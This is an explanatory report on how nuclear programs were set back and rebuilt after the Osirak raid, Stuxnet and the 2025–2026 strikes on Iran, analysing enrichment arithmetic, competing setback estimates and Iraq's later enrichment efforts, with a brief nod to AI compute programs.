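# How nuclear programs rebuilt after Osirak, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran, and what this suggests about AI programs

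## What a nuclear program needs, and what it means to set one back

A nuclear program is the set of plants, materials and people a state uses to work on nuclear energy, whether for electricity, research, weapons, or a mix that outsiders cannot easily identify. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. The first was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway.

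Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm broke machines at Iran's Natanz plant. In June 2025, and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites from the air. Each attack led to disputes over how long it had delayed the program and what the attacked state would do during the delay. Analysts use the term "reconstitution" for rebuilding a program's ability to reach its goal, by the old route or a new one. Writers on AI policy have taken up the same problem, since a state that lost the chips and data centers behind its most capable AI models could also try to rebuild.

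### Two routes to the material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Hickey (2021), in *Breaking down the jargon*, calls producing this material the biggest obstacle to building a bomb, which is why attackers target the plants that make it.

Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, and in a reactor some of its atoms absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the used fuel among intensely radioactive by-products, and it can't be used in a weapon until a reprocessing plant separates it out chemically. A state on this route therefore needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, judges reprocessing more demanding and more dangerous than uranium enrichment, and harder to hide. Iran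 has reactors but no reprocessing plant. Research reactors, such as Osirak, can serve either route. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that, depending on the fuel, the concern may be the uranium that goes in or the plutonium that comes out.

The other route starts from natural uranium, of which only 0.7% is uranium-235, the variety (or isotope) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Uranium-235 and the heavier uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemistry, so the plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. A centrifuge is a cylinder that spins a uranium gas at tens of thousands of revolutions per minute. The uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and operators draw off the enriched gas near the middle. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so they pass it through a linked group called a cascade. An Iranian cascade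 has roughly 160 to 180 centrifuges.

Engineers measure the sorting a centrifuge does in separative work units, or SWU. The IR-1, Iran's first model, does about 0.8 SWU a year, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025). The newer IR-6 does at least 6 and perhaps 10, though the upper figure rests on Iranian claims. The number of broken centrifuges is therefore a poor measure of lost capacity unless one also knows which models broke.

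Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched up to 5%, and research reactors on fuel of up to 20%. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% upward and as weapons-grade at about 90%. Before the June 2025 strikes Iran had reached 60%. Enriching uranium to 60% takes far more than two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, because most of the unwanted atoms are removed at the lower levels. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. To make those 7 atoms 5% of what remains, a plant has to remove about 860 of the others. Going from 5% to 20% means removing another 105, from 20% to 60% another 23, and from 60% to 90% only 4. Real plants lose some uranium-235 on the way, and separative work is not a simple count of atoms, but the work needed still falls steeply at each step.

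Just before the June 2025 attacks, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to inspectors' figures. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston 2026) calculates that making this stock took about 55,330 SWU and that bringing all of it to 90% would take 564 more, or about 1%. Holdren, who sets the target at 93%, finds 97% of the work already done. By either estimate, nearly all the work would survive in the canisters even if bombs destroyed every centrifuge that made the stock. Goldston estimates that a single cascade of IR-6 machines could finish enriching enough of the stock for one weapon every 25 days. Iran had 126 cascades of various models installed before the strikes.

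### From material to a weapon

A country with weapons-grade uranium must still turn it into a working bomb. This process, called weaponization, begins with converting the uranium from gas to metal and ends with a device that engineers trust to detonate. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* (Kelsey Davenport, July 2025) estimates that weaponization would take Iran months for a crude device and a year or more for a warhead that a ballistic missile could carry. Davenport expects that Iran would do this work at undeclared sites, where it would be harder to detect and disrupt than enrichment.

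American estimates vary too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US intelligence agencies estimated in 2015 that Iran would need one year for everything except the material, and a State Department official gave a similar figure in 2022. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said "several months" without explaining his assumptions. Iran could have made the material and worked on the device at the same time, so the total time could be shorter than the two durations added together.

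A state can get most of the way to a nuclear weapon without breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons, but as Hickey points out, it does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. Outsiders rely on safeguards, under which the state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked inspection body, uses visits, cameras and measurements to check that nobody diverts the material. These checks cover nuclear material better than the machines that enrich it. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and before the 2025 strikes they saw centrifuges only after Iran had installed them.

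An attack can also interrupt the record that inspectors keep, and the June 2025 bombing of Iran's plants thereby removed the best means of measuring the damage. The IAEA later said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iranian material at the struck sites, in a report seen by the Associated Press, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In November 2026 the agency still could not rule out diversion of Iranian material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

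### A difference between two dates

A setback is how much later a program reaches a stated goal than it would have without the attack. If a bomb would have been ready in 2030 and is instead ready in 2033, the setback is three years. Nobody can observe the first date, because the attack happened, so every estimate of a setback includes a guess about it.

The definition also requires a goal, which public estimates often leave out. After the June 2025 strikes, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, reportedly put the delay at a few months, while the US Director of National Intelligence said Iran would need "years" to rebuild three sites. The Arms Control Association asked whether officials were comparing with Iran's capacity before 13 June or its ability to weaponize. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Washington research center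 CSIS, attributed much of the disagreement to people answering different questions. In the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Nuclear Reconstitution Options*, Richard Nephew, a former US deputy envoy for Iran, similarly argued that governments disagreed perhaps most of all because each had its own benchmark for "reconstitution".

Three clocks get mixed up in these arguments.

The bomb clock is the time needed to make one weapon if leaders give the order now. It includes breakout time (the time to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb) and weaponization. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more. By May 2025, the deal had collapsed and Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week", so nearly all of Iran's bomb clock was weaponization. The one-year figure was based on the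 assumption that Iran would use its declared plants, but the Congressional Research Service notes that US officials thought it more likely to use secret ones.

The plant clock, the time it takes to restore an industrial plant to its old size, is usually much longer. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, suggested after the June strikes that Iran could have a few cascades spinning within months, but Iran had been running over a hundred before them. A state that only wants weapons doesn't have to wait for the full plant, because weapons take far less enrichment than electricity. On Holdren's figures, a large power reactor needs as much separative work every year as more than a dozen bombs. A weapons program can therefore be smaller, cheaper and easier to bury than the one the strikes destroyed.

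The decision clock is the time until leaders choose to build a bomb, which estimates based only on machines and material leave out. US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran stopped its weapons program in late 2003, and through 2025 they continued to assess that its supreme leader had not restarted it. For more than a year before the 2025 strikes, Iran could have made a bomb quickly, but there was no public evidence that it had decided to.

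### One attack, three setbacks

An invented example shows how far the clocks can diverge. Suppose a state has a half-built enrichment plant and a stock of 60% uranium, and a rival bombs the plant and the stock on 1 January 2030. Without the attack, its engineers could have had a bomb ready in six months if told to start that day. After the attack, they would need a year, because they would first have to dig out the uranium and set up a small hidden cascade. The plant will now reach full size in January 2035 instead of January 2031. Left alone, the leaders would have ordered a bomb in 2040, but the attack convinces them that only a bomb will prevent another attack, and they give the order in 2032.

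| Goal | Date without the attack | Date after the attack | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bomb, if leaders order it on the day of the attack | July 2030 | January 2031 | +6 months |
| Plant at full size | January 2031 | January 2035 | +4 years |
| Leaders order a bomb | January 2040 | January 2032 | −8 years |

A general who announces a four-year delay and an analyst who says six months are both right about the technical delay, but the attack still brought the bomb forward. Without the attack, the bomb would have arrived in July 2040. Even if building it in 2032 still takes a full year, it now arrives in January 2033, seven and a half years sooner.

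The setback is negative because of what the example assumes. If the leaders had been about to order a bomb on 2 January 2030, the attack could have sped up that decision by at most a day, and it would have delayed the work by six months. If the attack had frightened them into giving up for good, the setback would be permanent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what leaders would have done without an attack, which is the hardest part of the counterfactual to know.

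Analysts disagree about whether the attacks made Iran more or less likely to pursue a bomb. CSIS argued in July 2025 that the shock of the strikes, the killing of scientists and the proof of how deeply Israel had penetrated the state would all impede rebuilding. The Arms Control Association thought, also in July, that Iran might now want a bomb more, to deter the next attack. In May 2026, Holdren called Iran's incentives "surely greater" than before the second round of attacks. These are all judgments about motive, and the first two were made within weeks of the 2025 strikes.

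### What an attack can take and what it can leave

An attack moves different clocks depending on which parts of the program it reaches. Satellites can photograph sites and bombs can hit them, but some are protected by depth, and Israel had no conventional weapon able to destroy the buried plant at Fordow. Machines can be more fragile than the halls around them, because vibration or a sudden power cut can wreck a spinning centrifuge. But a state may hold spares that inspectors haven't counted. Losing sites and machines affects the plant clock most.

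Enriched material is small, portable and, as the arithmetic above suggests, the most valuable thing to save. If it survives along with a few machines and the people who know how to run them, the time needed to build a bomb may barely change. Expertise is also hard to destroy. Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, yet CSIS expects that Iran could replace them over time, and Iran Watch considers Iran's gains in centrifuge knowledge irreversible.

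Suppliers matter most to a state that bought its program abroad, because it has to find a willing seller again. Iran can make its own centrifuges, though sanctions and export controls may still slow it down. The last requirement is political will, the readiness of leaders to pay for a program, hide it and risk another attack. Weapons can't destroy political will directly, but an attack can strengthen or weaken it.

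### The attacks in order

- 1981: Israel bombed the Osirak research reactor in Iraq.
- Around 2009 and 2010: the Stuxnet worm broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.
- 13 June 2025: Israel struck Natanz and, later the same day, the uranium-processing complex at Esfahan.
- 19 June 2025: Israel struck the unfinished Khondab reactor at Arak.
- 21 June 2025: the United States bombed Fordow and Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Esfahan.
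- 28 February 2026: the United States and Israel went to war with Iran; within days satellite images showed damage at entrances to the Natanz plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026).

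## How close the Osirak reactor had brought Iraq to a bomb

The reactor that Israeli aircraft destroyed on 7 June 1981 had never run, so Iraq lost no plutonium in the raid. The size of the setback depends on how much plutonium Osirak would have made in the following years, with inspectors and French engineers watching. Published estimates imply that it would have taken between six months and thirty years to make enough for one weapon. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how Iraq would have used the reactor.

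### What France sold to Iraq

Osirak, which Iraq called Tammuz-1, was the larger of two French reactors at the Tuwaitha research center, about 25 kilometers from Baghdad. According to the United Nations' *Armed Israeli Aggression against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations and Its Grave Consequences* (1983), a study by six outside experts, the reactor was a copy of Osiris, a French reactor for testing materials. The core sat at the bottom of an open pool of water, inside a rectangular channel called the chimney, and anyone looking down could see every fuel element. Iraq was to use the reactor for experiments with neutron beams and to gain expertise for a nuclear power plant it hoped to buy.

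Osirak was designed to produce 40 megawatts of heat. Many accounts say 70, but that was the maximum for Osiris, the French reactor it was modeled on. The IAEA attributed Osirak's lower limit to the local climate and said that Iraq could not have raised it without substantial modifications. Plutonium output is roughly proportional to power, so even 70 megawatts would not have doubled Osirak's output.

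Israel Defense's *Operation Opera* describes the reactor that Iraq first requested from France, in late 1974, as a gas-cooled graphite reactor running on natural uranium, a type that France had used to make plutonium for its own weapons. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that it would have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused the request and, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also refused to sell Iraq a reprocessing plant.

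In 1975 France agreed to supply the Osiris type instead, with fuel enriched to 93%. It later tried to substitute a new fuel called Caramel, enriched to about 7% and useless as the core of a weapon. Iraq rejected the change, and in June 1980 France delivered a first batch of the original fuel.

### Israel's case for the raid

Israel said that Iraq was building Osirak to make bombs. According to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated*, published soon after the raid, Israel's main evidence was that Iraq had insisted on weapons-grade fuel and bought an Italian "hot cell", a shielded laboratory in which technicians could extract plutonium. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012), which is sympathetic to Israel, adds that a country with Iraq's oil did not need nuclear electricity. That argument applies to the power plant Iraq wanted later, not to Osirak, which would not have generated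 electricity.

Israel had several reasons to bomb the reactor when it did. Its military intelligence expected the reactor to start between July and November 1981, and Israel argued that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed this claim. Israel had also appealed unsuccessfully to France and Italy to stop helping Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin expected to lose the June 1981 election to Shimon Peres, who opposed the attack.

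### Stealing the fuel or making plutonium

Osirak offered Iraq two possible sources of fissile material. One was the reactor's fuel, which needed no further enrichment. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for one explosive device, and France had delivered about 12.5. Hans Gruemm, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, concluded in his December 1981 article *Safeguards and Tamuz* that Iraq could not have made a bomb from that amount.

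His sum covers only the French fuel. An older Soviet-built reactor stood on the same site, and the United Nations study lists about 15 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80% for it. The two stocks together exceed 25 kilograms, but to get that much Iraq would have had to take nearly all the fuel at Tuwaitha, which inspectors counted piece by piece. France planned six deliveries totaling 72 kilograms. According to the encyclopedia article *Operation Opera*, the contract reportedly allowed no more than 24 kilograms in Iraq at any time, just under the IAEA's threshold.

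The other source was plutonium. Osirak's own fuel would have produced almost none, because it contained so little uranium-238. Operators would have had to put natural uranium into the reactor, then remove and reprocess it. They could have placed about 20 uranium assemblies among the fuel elements inside the chimney. They could also have surrounded the chimney with a blanket of uranium to catch neutrons that would otherwise escape. A blanket would have produced far more plutonium, but it would have required conspicuous new structures and probably extra cooling.

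### How long 8 kilograms would have taken

The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, including an allowance for losses, as enough for one weapon. Each time below is that amount divided by an estimate of yearly output. Reiter collected the figures attributed to Israel, France, Iraq, the CIA and the Congressional Research Service. The IAEA's briefing paper of December 1981 is an appendix to the United Nations study.

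| Estimate | Assumed arrangement | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruemm, 1981 | Best possible, with a blanket | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months |
| CIA, 1983 | With a blanket | 10 kg | About 10 months |
| Israel | Not stated | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | Not stated | 4 kg | 2 years |
| IAEA briefing paper, 1981 | Inside the chimney only, at 40 megawatts | Up to 2 kg | 4 years or more |
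| Iraq, late 1979 | Not stated | 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA, 1983 | Without a blanket | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Congressional Research Service, 1981 | "Most likely" conditions, no inspector notices | 0.3 to 0.8 kg (worked back from the time) | 10 to 30 years |

In the same month, the IAEA produced one estimate of six to twelve months and another of at least four years. Both can be right, because Gruemm described the best arrangement physically possible and the briefing paper described one that Iraq might have hoped to hide. The CIA's estimate of plutonium output rises tenfold if a uranium blanket is added, but the agency wrote that it "strongly" believed Iraq would have had difficulty building one without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

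The reactor's heat output allows a rough check on the high figures. Splitting one gram of uranium-235 releases about one megawatt-day, so a 40-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year splits about 12 kilograms. Each split atom frees 2.4 neutrons on average. One of these has to split another atom to keep the reaction going, which leaves at most 1.4 to make plutonium, or about 17 kilograms a year if nothing else absorbed any neutrons. Water and metal always absorb some. Gruemm's upper figure is therefore close to the physical limit. Jeremy Tamsett, in a 2004 defense of the raid that Reiter criticizes, assumed 25 kilograms a year, more than Osirak could have made at 40 megawatts even running all year.

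Each party behind these figures had an interest in how high they were. Israel had to justify an attack that the UN Security Council had unanimously condemned, and the IAEA was defending its inspections. France had sold the reactor and had a motive to make it look harmless, but its figure is twice the one in the IAEA's briefing paper.

Wilson's estimate doesn't fit the table. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist calls Iraqi effort to make A-arms unlikely*, he wrote in *Nature* in 1983 that the reactor was unsuited to making enough plutonium for weapons and that Iraq would need another nine years to develop a weapon. Osirak had already been destroyed by then, so the nine years must describe a program without it. They can't be used to calculate how much plutonium the reactor would have made, even though 8 kilograms over nine years comes to 0.9 kilograms a year, close to the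 CIA's lower figure.

Reiter considers the reactor a poor source of plutonium but gives no output figure of his own. He puts more weight on the argument that Iraq would have lost its fuel supply once it began producing plutonium.

These times cover only producing the plutonium. Iraq would also have had to separate it and build a device. Umberto Colombo, who chaired Italy's nuclear energy commission, told Time that the Italian equipment could not make plutonium for bombs. His French counterpart, Michel Pecqueur, granted that Iraq could have extracted a "significant quantity" in the hot cell, but he thought the work would be difficult for Iraqi technicians and easy to detect.

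### What inspectors and French engineers would have noticed

According to the IAEA's briefing paper, its inspectors would have visited about once a month, and hiding plutonium production from them would have meant changing the reactor core between visits. After each visit, operators would have had to rearrange some 35 fuel elements and insert about 20 uranium assemblies, each a meter long and weighing up to 20 kilograms. Before the next visit, they would have had to remove the assemblies, which would by then be intensely radioactive, in heavy shielded flasks and return the fuel to its original arrangement. Producing enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 500 assemblies and more than 1,000 movements, plus another 200 to replace spent fuel. Automatic cameras were to photograph the reactor hall every few minutes.

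Fuel consumption would have been even harder to disguise. Making plutonium this way would have used up the whole fuel load three or four times a year, far more than research required. France supplied the fuel and notified the IAEA of its shipments, so both would have seen the demand rise. Pecqueur said France would have stopped deliveries.

French staff would also have been at the reactor until 1989, under a secret agreement that France disclosed after the raid. If Osirak had started in late 1981 and made 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, Iraq would have had its first 8 kilograms in late 1985. At the French figure of 4 kilograms a year, it would have had them in late 1983. Both dates fall before 1989, so Iraq would have had to deceive the French staff.

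Roger Richter, an American who resigned from the IAEA's inspectorate after the raid, told a Senate committee that Iraq could have concealed the work between visits. He had never inspected the reactor. According to the abstract of *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, his complaints included that inspectors gave advance notice and that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. The IAEA replied that Iraq had also accepted French and Swiss inspectors. The French visit it cited took place in November 1981, five months after the raid, so it is weak evidence of what Iraq would have accepted before the raid.

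A better objection is that much of the planned monitoring was not yet in place in June 1981. The IAEA was still drafting the document that would have required the cameras. Inspectors were coming two or three times a year, which Gruemm defended by saying there was too little fuel for a bomb; he planned visits every two weeks once there was enough. Iraq had also put off an inspection in November 1980, citing its war with Iran, and inspectors did not get in until January 1981.

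Even perfect inspections of the reactor would have covered only part of Tuwaitha. The IAEA (1992) later acknowledged that the buildings it inspected there occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq could not have hidden a second Osirak in the rest, but inspectors could not know what else went on there.

### If Iraq had expelled them

The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman accepted that safeguards worked while a state respected them. Gruemm quotes his objection that a state could repudiate them unilaterally or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

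Had Iraq done so, it could have built the blanket openly, and the higher estimates in the table would apply. But fuel deliveries would have stopped. With two loads on hand, the most the contract reportedly allowed, and a reactor that used three or four a year, Iraq could have run Osirak for six to eight months. In that time the reactor would have made little more than 1 kilogram of plutonium inside the chimney. With a blanket, at Gruemm's rates, it would have made between 4 and 11 kilograms, or between roughly half a weapon's worth and slightly more than one. Iraq would also have had to build the blanket and run the reactor without French engineers.

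Using the reactor's fuel directly in a bomb would have been simpler. Two fresh loads contained 24 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, nearly enough for one device, and the Soviet-supplied uranium would have made up the difference. The detection argument is weakest against this version of Ne'eman's objection, because inspectors can report that a state has seized its fuel but can't take it back. Gruemm replied that French engineers would have handed over the reactor only after running it long enough to make the fuel highly radioactive, and so slower to turn into a weapon.

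Caramel fuel would have closed this route. Reiter thinks France might well have insisted on it even without the raid, since François Mitterrand, who became president in May 1981, wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Mitterrand concluded after his election that he was bound by the existing contract. After the raid, France announced that it would supply only Caramel fuel for any rebuilt reactor, but that doesn't show what it would have done if the raid hadn't happened.

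Gruemm conceded part of Ne'eman's point. Detection deters a government only if it expects punishment, and he openly asked whether UN sanctions would work as well as inspections did. Expelling the inspectors would at least have warned other governments, but the warning would have been less useful to Israel, which believed it could not safely bomb a running reactor.

### Capacity and intent

Calculations like these can show how much plutonium a given arrangement would produce and how hard it would be to hide, but not whether Iraq meant to try. The IAEA's briefing paper left that judgment to governments. But Wilson, in a later statement to the Institute for Public Accuracy, called Iraq's program before 1981 peaceful, citing the safeguards on the reactor and a design unsuited to making bombs. The design is poor evidence of peaceful intent, because Iraq had first asked for a reactor much better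 suited to making plutonium and France had declined to sell it.

Other evidence points towards a weapon. According to Reiter, Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly in 1975 that the deal with France had begun the work of making "an Arab atomic weapon", whatever its declared purpose. Reiter also cites the memoir of the Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza, which says that Hussein ordered scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb in defiance of the treaty. Former colleagues have challenged Hamza's reliability, and *Osirak Revisited* (Lewis, 2005) reports that other Iraqi scientists have denied that Osirak was part of a weapons program.

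Iraq's own estimate, from late 1979, of 2 kilograms of plutonium a year suggests that someone there had at least considered using the reactor to produce it, and knew that making enough for one bomb would take about four years even if nobody interfered.

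## What Iraq built after the raid

Iraq spent the 1980s trying to enrich uranium in secret. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, it had several thousand people at work and almost no enriched uranium. This outline is no longer in dispute, because international inspectors took the program apart after the war and the American-led invasion of 2003 gave researchers access to captured records and to the scientists themselves. Historians know much less about what Iraq would have done if it had kept Osirak, and researchers still disagree about how much of the enrichment effort the raid caused.

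### Ambition without a program

Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb before Israel attacked. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Saddam repeatedly told aides in private between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Ramberg cites a study of Iraqi records that the United States captured after 2003. In 1979 Iraq also began buying large quantities of uranium abroad and reported only some of the purchases to the IAEA, according to *Nuclear*, the 2004 findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched occupied Iraq for banned weapons.

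Saddam did not yet have an organization that could build a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on Iraqi sources, including interviews with the program's leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar. She found that the program was in a state of "drift" just before the raid. It needed larger facilities outside IAEA safeguards, steadier political direction and basic organizational resources. Without them, she wrote, Iraq's pursuit of a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Ramberg).

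Jafar was in detention. Reiter writes that the regime suspected him of collaborating with the opposition, while Ramberg writes that he had complained about the arrest of a colleague, Hussain al-Shahristani. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, and Iranian aircraft had struck the Tuwaitha research center in the war's first weeks.

In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, which draws on her study, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a larger reactor, outside safeguards, that could make plutonium in quantity. This would explain why Saddam talked of an Arab bomb but bought a reactor poorly suited to making one. If she is right, the raid deprived Iraq of a place to train more than of a source of plutonium.

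Imad Khadduri, another physicist in the program, said in an account published by Ynetnews that until the raid the scientists were "only dabbling" in calculations about reactor fuel.

### The order to build a bomb

In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam brought Jafar back to work on the nuclear program, which Jafar later ran. When they met, Saddam asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons and Iraq could not. He told Jafar that Iraq would recover from the bombing and build a nuclear weapon in secret. "From today, that's our goal," he said. Reiter's account of the meeting comes from the memoirs of Jafar, Khadduri and Khidhir Hamza.

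After the raid, Jafar advised Saddam against leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Iraq's enemies would take withdrawal as proof of its real intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said, according to a book by Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory that Reiter cites. IAEA inspectors therefore kept visiting Tuwaitha, where they could confirm that Osirak was destroyed, and Iraq let outsiders conclude that its nuclear ambitions had ended too. Iraq also asked the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, how to protect itself from another raid. According to the former UN inspector Scott Ritter, the KGB taught Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories and to hide the heat they gave off. He said it also showed them how to build walls that would blow away when a bomb hit, leaving the structure standing for quick repair.

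In January 1982, Iraq's atomic energy commission set up an Office of Studies and Development to find a way of enriching uranium for a weapon. The Iraq Survey Group puts its staff at no more than several hundred. Work on designing a weapon came much later. In April 1987 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the state's technical industries, formed a team to study what a nuclear weapons program would require, and its report became the basis for the formal program. A weapons group joined the enrichment groups in April 1988, and in August Iraq began building a center for weapon development at Al Athir.

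The program's start can therefore be dated either to the order to Jafar, within months of the raid, or to when Iraq set up a team to plan an actual weapon, nearly six years after the raid.

### Magnets, barriers and centrifuges

Saddam kept pursuing reactors for a time after the raid. Fanack, a Middle East news and reference site, says Iraq aimed both to replace Osirak and to develop enrichment. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a new French reactor, but France eventually declined to rebuild Osirak. In 1985 Iraq started Project 182, a secret project to build a heavy-water reactor, based on a Canadian model, that would produce plutonium. Engineers planned to salvage pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the wreck of Osirak. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that the project had never gone beyond "theoretical studies".

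Uranium enrichment became Iraq's main route to a bomb, and its scientists tried several methods at once. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) reports that Saddam had told them not to seek help abroad, so they favored methods they could develop with their own engineers. Their first choice was electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS, which the United States had used in the Second World War. In EMIS, electrically charged uranium atoms travel in a beam past powerful magnets, which bend the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply than the uranium-238 atoms, so the two kinds land in separate collectors (Wisconsin Project, *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*). One pass doesn't enrich uranium enough for a weapon, and Iraq's design needed several to reach 93%. Scientists at Tuwaitha began work in 1982 with a separator whose beam curved on a radius of 400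 millimeters.

The second method was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* places this work in three large buildings at Tuwaitha from 1982 until mid-1987. In August 1987 the diffusion group left the atomic energy commission, moved to Rashidiya in Baghdad and took up centrifuges under Kamil. Progress was slow until August 1988, when German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad and the Iraqis immediately copied them. Kamil had decided to ignore Saddam's rule about foreign help. Later documents drew on technology from URENCO, the European enrichment consortium, and European firms sold Iraq machinery to make the parts.

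FAS also lists two chemical methods, one developed in Japan and one in France. The table shows the four larger efforts, with details from the Iraq Survey Group, the Middle East Policy Council and Reiter.

| Route | Years | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | 1982 to 1991 | Plant at Tarmiya starting up, with micrograms of enriched uranium made |
| Gaseous diffusion | 1982 to 1987 | Research only; the group switched to centrifuges |
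| Centrifuges | 1987 to 1991 | One machine running on a test stand |
| Project 182 reactor | 1985 to 1988 | Theoretical studies |

Iraq failed to replace the reactor it lost and spent most of its effort on a different fissile material. It did not reconstitute its program in the narrow sense of restoring what the bombing destroyed.

### People, money and delay

Reiter's figures for the program's growth are the most quoted. Citing Jafar's memoir and an interview with Hamza, he writes that it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. According to the Middle East Policy Council, David Kay, who led inspections in 1991, also spoke of 7,000 scientists, plus 20,000 other workers. The Council reports a cost estimate of $5 billion that later doubled.

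Reiter does not say what period either budget covers, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The Iraq Survey Group's count of "several thousand personnel" in early 1991 includes all staff, not only scientists. Even so, no source disputes that the program grew enormously. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nuclear security nonprofit, counts 10 major nuclear installations and more than 20 supporting factories across the 1970s and 1980s.

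The timing of the growth matters more for the argument about the raid. The office had a few hundred people in 1982, and Iraq began building its large EMIS plant at Tarmiya only in late 1987 and Al Athir in 1988. The Iraq Survey Group writes that Iraq studied various methods during the war with Iran but took serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure only near the end of the war.

The scientists also worked badly together. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him. According to Braut-Hegghammer, they spent days in meetings blaming one another, and when they could no longer deny the delay they blamed an agency outside the program. Kamil ran that agency, and Saddam responded by putting him in charge of the whole effort. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately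 caused delays but never carried out the threat.

Braut-Hegghammer traces these failures to the kind of state Saddam had built. Dictators who concentrate power weaken the institutions that could plan and check a large technical project, and their scientists pass on only selected information. If she is right, the same officials would probably have managed a plutonium program based on Osirak just as poorly.

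It is less clear how much secrecy added to the delay. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, summarize Braut-Hegghammer as finding that the raid forced Iraq into greater secrecy, which slowed the work. Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid, likewise argued that scattering the program among hidden sites made it harder to coordinate. Reiter replied that Tamsett gave no examples, and that Iraqi physicists had heard a presentation on the diffusion work at a conference in 1984. That openness suggests secrecy did not slow the program much.

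### The crash effort after Kuwait

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, war with the United States was likely, and Iraq began an emergency effort to build one nuclear weapon. It planned to seize the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha that the IAEA was safeguarding, extract the uranium, and enrich part of it further in a cascade of about 50 centrifuges.

This was close to what Yuval Ne'eman had warned of in 1981, that a government could respect safeguards until it no longer wanted to. The raid had wrecked Osirak but left its weapons-grade French fuel in Iraq.

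Reiter estimates that the cascade was to enrich about 14 kilograms of uranium, already at 80%. This uranium contained roughly 11 kilograms of uranium-235, enough to make 12 kilograms at 93% if none was lost. Adding the 12 kilograms of French fuel gives 24 kilograms, just under the IAEA's threshold for one device. The fuel's suppliers had already done nearly all the enrichment, so a very small cascade could have done the rest.

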